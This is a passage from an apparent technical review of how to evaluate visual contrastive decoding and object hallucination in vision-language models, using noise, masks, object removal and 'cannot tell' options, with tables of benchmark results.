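VCD computes the noisy pass anyway, so scoring its answers takes almost no extra computation. Yin and colleagues did this for LLaVA-1.5 and found more misses but no increase in false yeses. An appendix by Lan and colleagues gives both error rates for newer models, on 300 POPE questions with "unknown" as a third option. They blended each image with random noise instead of using VCD's diffusion noise. The table covers the four models that almost never chose "unknown". Each cell gives the false-yes rate, then the miss rate, in per cent.

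| Model | Clean image | Three quarters blacked out | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 / 8 | 5 / 39 | 6 / 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1 / 5 | 4 / 42 | 7 / 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 / 7 | 3 / 41 | 7 / 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2 / 3 | 2 / 36 | 16 / 39 |

Noise mainly caused misses in all four models, as the lost-evidence reading predicts, but it also increased false yes answers. The increase was about 20 questions for InternVL3-8B, from roughly 3 of the 151 absent objects to 23, and only about three to nine for the other three models. Yin and colleagues' statement that contrastive samples "do not induce hallucinations" is therefore too strong for newer models.

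Gemma-3-12B behaved differently again, with noise making it both abstain more and invent more. With 50% noise it chose "unknown" for 36% of the questions. The published rates imply that it did so for about 80 of the absent objects and 30 of the present ones, and that its false yeses doubled, from about 18 to 36. With 75% noise it answered only "unknown" or "Yes", and 40% of its yeses were wrong.

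Lan and colleagues also tested captions on AMBER, a benchmark that measures both invented objects and coverage, the share of annotated content that a caption mentions. With 75% noise, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose for all seven models, by 0.8 to 4.9 points, while coverage fell for six. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell for four models and rose for three. Part of the rise in the share of invented objects therefore comes from captions naming fewer real ones. Only Gemma-3-12B had a sizeable increase in captions with invented objects, from 26.7% to 33.6%.

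### What the model answers without a picture

If noise makes the model rely more on its prior, its answers on noised images should move toward the answers it gives with no image. Evaluations usually substitute a blank image for no image, but a model can answer very differently in the two cases.

On an entirely black image, LLaVA-1.5 and the three Qwen3-VL models that Lan and colleagues tested answered "No" to every POPE question. Those answers are correct, since a black image contains no chair or dog. They show how the models respond to an empty picture, which may not match their priors. Liu and colleagues found that answers to the GQA questions leaned toward "Yes" when no image was given.

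The best direct comparison is in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026), where models chose actions from images of a road. Replacing the road with a grey rectangle changed the choice of SmolVLM, a small open model, on only 10% of the images, while removing the image changed it on 90%.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked models whether X-rays showed particular findings, such as pneumonia. When they replaced every X-ray with the same image of pure noise, the three multimodal models that normally used the image never answered "Yes". With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions and MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1%, while Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any. A good evaluation should therefore test models with no image, a blank image and pure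 noise.

The question format matters just as much. On the black image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" about every object on POPE, yet 95.5% of its AMBER captions contained invented objects, as did 64.3% of LLaVA-1.5's. Lan and colleagues caution that such extreme caption results may partly reflect the scoring. Even so, the contrast supports the earlier suggestion that a model invents more when it is asked to name something than when it can answer "No".

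Accuracy without an image is a poor measure of the prior on yes-or-no questions, because guessing does so well. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), five models answered 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 86% of the yes-or-no questions, but at least one of five random guessers would be right on 97%. On open-ended questions, where guessing has no fixed success rate, the models' figure was 17.5%. The rate of "Yes" answers for each object is more informative, and the lead of "Yes" over "No" in logits is better still. If the prior drives the model's answers under noise, the model should invent the objects for which "Yes" had a high lead without an image.

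### Noise in one place

Noise over the whole image hides the object and the scene around it, and may also make the model rely less on the image in general. To separate these effects, an evaluator can add noise only to the area containing the object, and then only to an area of the same size elsewhere. If the answer changes only in the first case, a general reaction to damaged images can't be the cause.

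Lotfinia and colleagues ran this test with black masks instead of noise. They used 452 questions about findings that were present, each with a region marked by a radiologist. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed when they covered the marked region, an equal area in a far corner, or an equal area in a comparable part of the chest, usually its mirror image.

| Model | Marked region | Far corner | Comparable area |
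|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 |

The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of control area. Covering the finding seems to matter a good deal for Qwen3-VL-32B when the control is the corner, but only about four points of the effect are specific to the finding when the control is a comparable area. Likewise, the control for a cup on a table should be another part of the table rather than a patch of blank wall.

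The mask must also cover every instance of the object. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one marked region, and the mask covered only one of them. Some models may have kept answering "Yes" because the finding was still visible.

Finally, the test needs questions about absent objects. All 452 findings were present, so MedGemma-27B-text, which received no image, scored 91.8% on these questions by usually answering "Yes". When the object is absent, the evaluator can add noise to an area where it would plausibly be and check whether the model starts to report it.

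### Whether the object is still visible

When a model misses an object in a noised image, the miss counts as lost evidence only if the noise removed the evidence. The most direct check is to show people the same noised image, at the resolution the model receives, and ask them the same question. If they can see the object, the model failed to perceive evidence that was still there. Lotfinia and colleagues had three radiologists read the same displays as the models. The two who read a balanced set of 200 cases were right on 86% and 82% of them, compared with 50% to 73% for the models.

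An object detector is cheaper than a panel of people, but its results are harder to interpret. If it finds the cup in the noised image, and finds no cup in a noised copy with the cup removed, then the noised image still contains evidence of the cup. If it misses the cup, the evidence may be lost, or the detector may have failed because it was trained on clean images.

Asking the model a different question can also reveal evidence that survived the distortion. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) distorted a photograph with an adversarial attack, a pattern designed to mislead the model. The model failed to identify the objects when asked to list them, but it correctly named a dog when asked about the object on the left. One example can't show how common this is, and the second question presupposes that there is an object on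 the left. Asking the same question about an empty side of the image would show whether the model invents an object to fit the question.

An evaluator can test Yin and colleagues' claim that the model overlooks objects *at random* by drawing new noise for the same image several times. Suppose the model misses 40% of the objects in each of two draws. If the misses are random, it should miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the objects in both draws. If the same objects vanish every time, that figure should be close to 40%. Testing several noise levels is also useful, provided that the evaluator reports how much of the image's contrast survives as well as the number of noise steps.

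Some models also give different outputs for identical input, which can look like an effect of the noise. In the road experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's output changed on 2% of identical images and Kimi K3's on 79%. An evaluator should measure this rate before attributing any change to a new noise draw.

### Removing the object cleanly

A mask hides an object but shows that something is covered, so guessing that a chair is behind it may be reasonable. If an editor removes the chair and fills in the background, the only correct answer to "Is there a chair in the image?" is "No". Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *BEAF* on this idea.

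They started with 500 MSCOCO photographs and made 1,727 edited copies, removing all objects of one kind from each. One program outlined the objects and another filled the gaps. People then checked the results and retouched those with leftover shadows or fragments, since a visible tail, for example, could show that a cat had been there. The benchmark has 26,118 image-question pairs, and the correct answer is "No" for 68% of them.

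For questions about the removed object, the measures depend on the answers before and after the edit.

| Before removal | After removal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding |
| Yes | Yes | Stubbornness, positive |
| No | No | Stubbornness, negative |
| No | Yes | Ignorance |

Another measure, indecision, is the share of questions about *other* objects on which the model switches between right and wrong after the edit. A model that always answers "No" would have 68% accuracy on BEAF but score zero on true understanding.

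Positive stubbornness is a hallucination after the edit, whether it comes from the prior or the rest of the scene, while negative stubbornness is a miss on the original photograph. BEAF doesn't add noise, but an evaluator could use its pairs to test the VCD dispute by adding the same noise to both images in a pair. The question, the prior and the rest of the scene would be the same for both, so any difference in the yes-rates would come from the object. Noise is hiding evidence if it lowers the yes-rate for the original photograph only, and causing hallucinations if it raises the yes-rate for the edited copy.

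Moon and colleagues tested LLaVA, InstructBLIP, Shikra and mPLUG-Owl, which are now mainly of historical interest. The closest results for newer models come from Lan and colleagues, who replaced the original object with an unrelated one. The "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit averaged 4.56 on the original images, 1.05 after the replacement and −0.14 on a black image. So about three quarters of the image's support for "Yes" came from the object, and the rest came from its surroundings.

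Other benchmarks are designed to separate priors from perception by using questions where the two conflict. Lan and colleagues cite HallusionBench and VLind-Bench (2025), which measures language priors. For VCD, an evaluator could add noise to pictures of wrongly coloured objects, as suggested for the banana example. If the model then switched to the usual colour, the prior would have replaced something the model could previously see. An answer of "grey" or "cannot tell" would mean that the model had lost the colour without relying on the prior.

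### Offering "cannot tell"

A model that can't see an object must still answer "Yes" or "No" on POPE. Adding a "cannot tell" option shows whether an error was a forced guess. The evaluator should count abstentions separately, because treating them as misses would hide the difference between lost evidence and hallucination.

In recent studies, models varied widely in how they used an option to abstain, and in whether they refused without one. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused a question when the images were missing. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested abstention on views where something blocked the evidence. No model had both precision and recall above 55%, so each either abstained on many answerable questions or answered many unanswerable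 ones.

A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that the model detected anything in the image, and it may not even reflect a prior about the object. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA failed to abstain on 99% of unanswerable questions with answer options, and it mostly picked the first option. Shuffling the options would reveal this position bias. PaliGemma often gave a stock apology saying it was not trained to answer the question, which shouldn't count as a judgement about the image.

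The wording of the option to abstain also matters. Zhang and colleagues scored each model by its correct answers plus its justified abstentions, and changing only this wording moved the score by up to 9.3 points. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) compares whether models abstain unprompted with whether they can judge, when asked, if a question is answerable. An evaluation of noised images could include both tests, since a model may recognise that the evidence is missing and still answer.

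VCD can also suppress abstentions that the model would otherwise make. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 512 VizWiz questions, which blind people asked about their own photographs. The official label for 166 of the questions is "unanswerable". The table gives the percentage of these 166 on which each model abstained without any added invitation to do so.

| Model | Without VCD | With VCD |
|---|---|---|
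| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.5 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25.3 | 6.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16.3 | 15.1 |

They avoid the problem by keeping the invitation out of the contrast:

score = clean logit with the invitation + α × (clean logit − noisy logit, both without it)

With this change, and with wording chosen separately for each model, the same five models abstained on 51% to 80% of the unanswerable questions. Between 52% and 69% of their abstentions were justified, and the rest were on questions that had an answer. To test the effect of noise, an evaluator should first run the noisy pass alone with the "cannot tell" option, because the subtraction may erase the response the evaluator wants to measure.

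### Noise as unfamiliar input

A third explanation for errors on noised images is that the model saw few such images in training, so its encoder handles noise badly even when the object is still visible. Such errors would often look like lost evidence, because the model would miss objects that are present.

An evaluator can test this by comparing noise with other kinds of damage that hide the same amount, such as blur, masks or downsampling (shrinking the image and enlarging it again). To match them, the evaluator can, for example, adjust each kind of damage until people can identify 70% of the objects. Blurred and low-resolution photographs are common, so a model has probably seen many of them. If the model misses far more objects under noise than under matched blur, unfamiliarity is the likely reason. If it misses about the same number under every kind of damage, lost evidence is enough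 to explain the misses.

Masks need particular care because a missing region can bias a model even when it hides no evidence. In the X-ray study, a black rectangle in a far corner changed 3% to 10% of the correct answers, although it was well away from the marked finding in nearly every case. Adding a second mask elsewhere, or using a fill that matches the background, helps estimate this effect.

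In a rough comparison based on Lan and colleagues' results, blacking out three quarters of the image and adding 75% noise caused similar miss rates in InternVL3-8B, 36% and 39%. But the false-yes rate was 2% with the black mask and 16% with noise. Noise evidently did more to this model than hide objects. It may have created patterns that the encoder misread, or left the scene visible enough for the model to guess objects from its prior. For LLaVA-1.5, the false-yes rates were almost equal, at 5% and 6%.

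This comparison cannot replace proper matching, because it measures lost information by the model's own misses, which are what need explaining. The two kinds of damage also hide different information, since the black mask removes whole regions and leaves the rest intact, while noise weakens detail everywhere. Downsampling is closer to noise in that respect. Lee and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL were similarly uncertain on noised and downsampled images, which is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause for those two models.

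### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has photographs of 100 objects and a copy of each photograph with the object removed. The evaluator asks people and three models whether the object is in each image. Each cell in this table gives the number of "Yes" answers for the 100 originals and then for the 100 edited copies. All the numbers are invented.

| Version of the image | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
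|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 / 1 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| Noise everywhere | 70 / 2 | 84 / 45 | 68 / 8 | 35 / 4 |
| Noise on the object's area | 71 / 2 | 83 / 41 | 69 / 9 | 58 / 7 |
| Noise on an equal area elsewhere | 98 / 1 | 90 / 12 | 89 / 10 | 61 / 7 |
| Blur matched to "noise everywhere" | 70 / 2 | 85 / 44 | 67 / 8 | 69 / 9 |

With noise everywhere, accuracy is 69.5% for Model A, 80% for Model B and 65.5% for Model C. A and C make opposite errors, but readers of a study that reported only accuracy would conclude that the two models have much the same problem.

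Model A hallucinates. Its false "yes" answers rise from 10 to 45, and they rise almost as much when the noise covers only the place where the object had been. Matched blur has the same effect, so the rise isn't specific to noise. The model apparently fills in whatever is obscured. If most of the 45 became "cannot tell" when that option was available, they would be forced guesses.

Model B loses evidence. It misses about as many objects as people do under both noise and blur, noise elsewhere in the image hardly affects it, and its false yeses don't increase.

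Model C is unfamiliar with noise. In noisy images, it reports only 35 objects where people see 70, yet it does as well as people on the matched blur. It also gives 29 fewer correct answers when the noise is away from the object.

VCD's rationale fits only Model A. For B and C, the subtraction would mostly push answers toward "Yes". Even for A, the counts don't show that VCD would work, because the 35 new false yeses don't indicate how noise affects the 10 from the clean pass. The evaluator would also need the logits. Real models may mix these patterns, as InternVL3-8B seems to.

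### Cost and coverage

Several of the controls need almost no extra computation. On yes-or-no questions, the first three rows of this table require only the saved logits from one run of the clean and noisy passes.

| Control | Extra cost | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, and the constraint alone | None with saved logits | Yin and colleagues, Bendre and colleagues |
| Noisy pass alone, with both errors | None with saved logits | Yin and colleagues; Lan and colleagues with other noise |
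| Constant shift | None with saved logits | Bendre and colleagues |
| Blank or missing image | One run for each | Lan and colleagues (black), Liu and colleagues (missing), Lotfinia and colleagues (missing) |
| "Cannot tell" on damaged images | A longer prompt and new runs | Lan and colleagues |
| Repeated noise draws | One run for each draw | No object-by-object results |
| Damage to the object only, then elsewhere | Object locations | Lotfinia and colleagues, with black masks |
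| Clean removal of the object | Editing and human checks | Moon and colleagues, without noise |
| Visibility to people | Paid viewers | Lotfinia and colleagues, on X-rays |
| Noise and blur matched by visibility | Paid viewers and several strengths | None of these studies |

MSCOCO, POPE's best-known image set, already provides object locations, so noising single objects would take fairly little work. The human checks would take more work, but a few hundred noised images would be enough to reveal a gap as large as Model C's. None of these studies combines VCD's own noise with cleanly edited pairs and a check of what people can still see, though that combination would best separate the three explanations.
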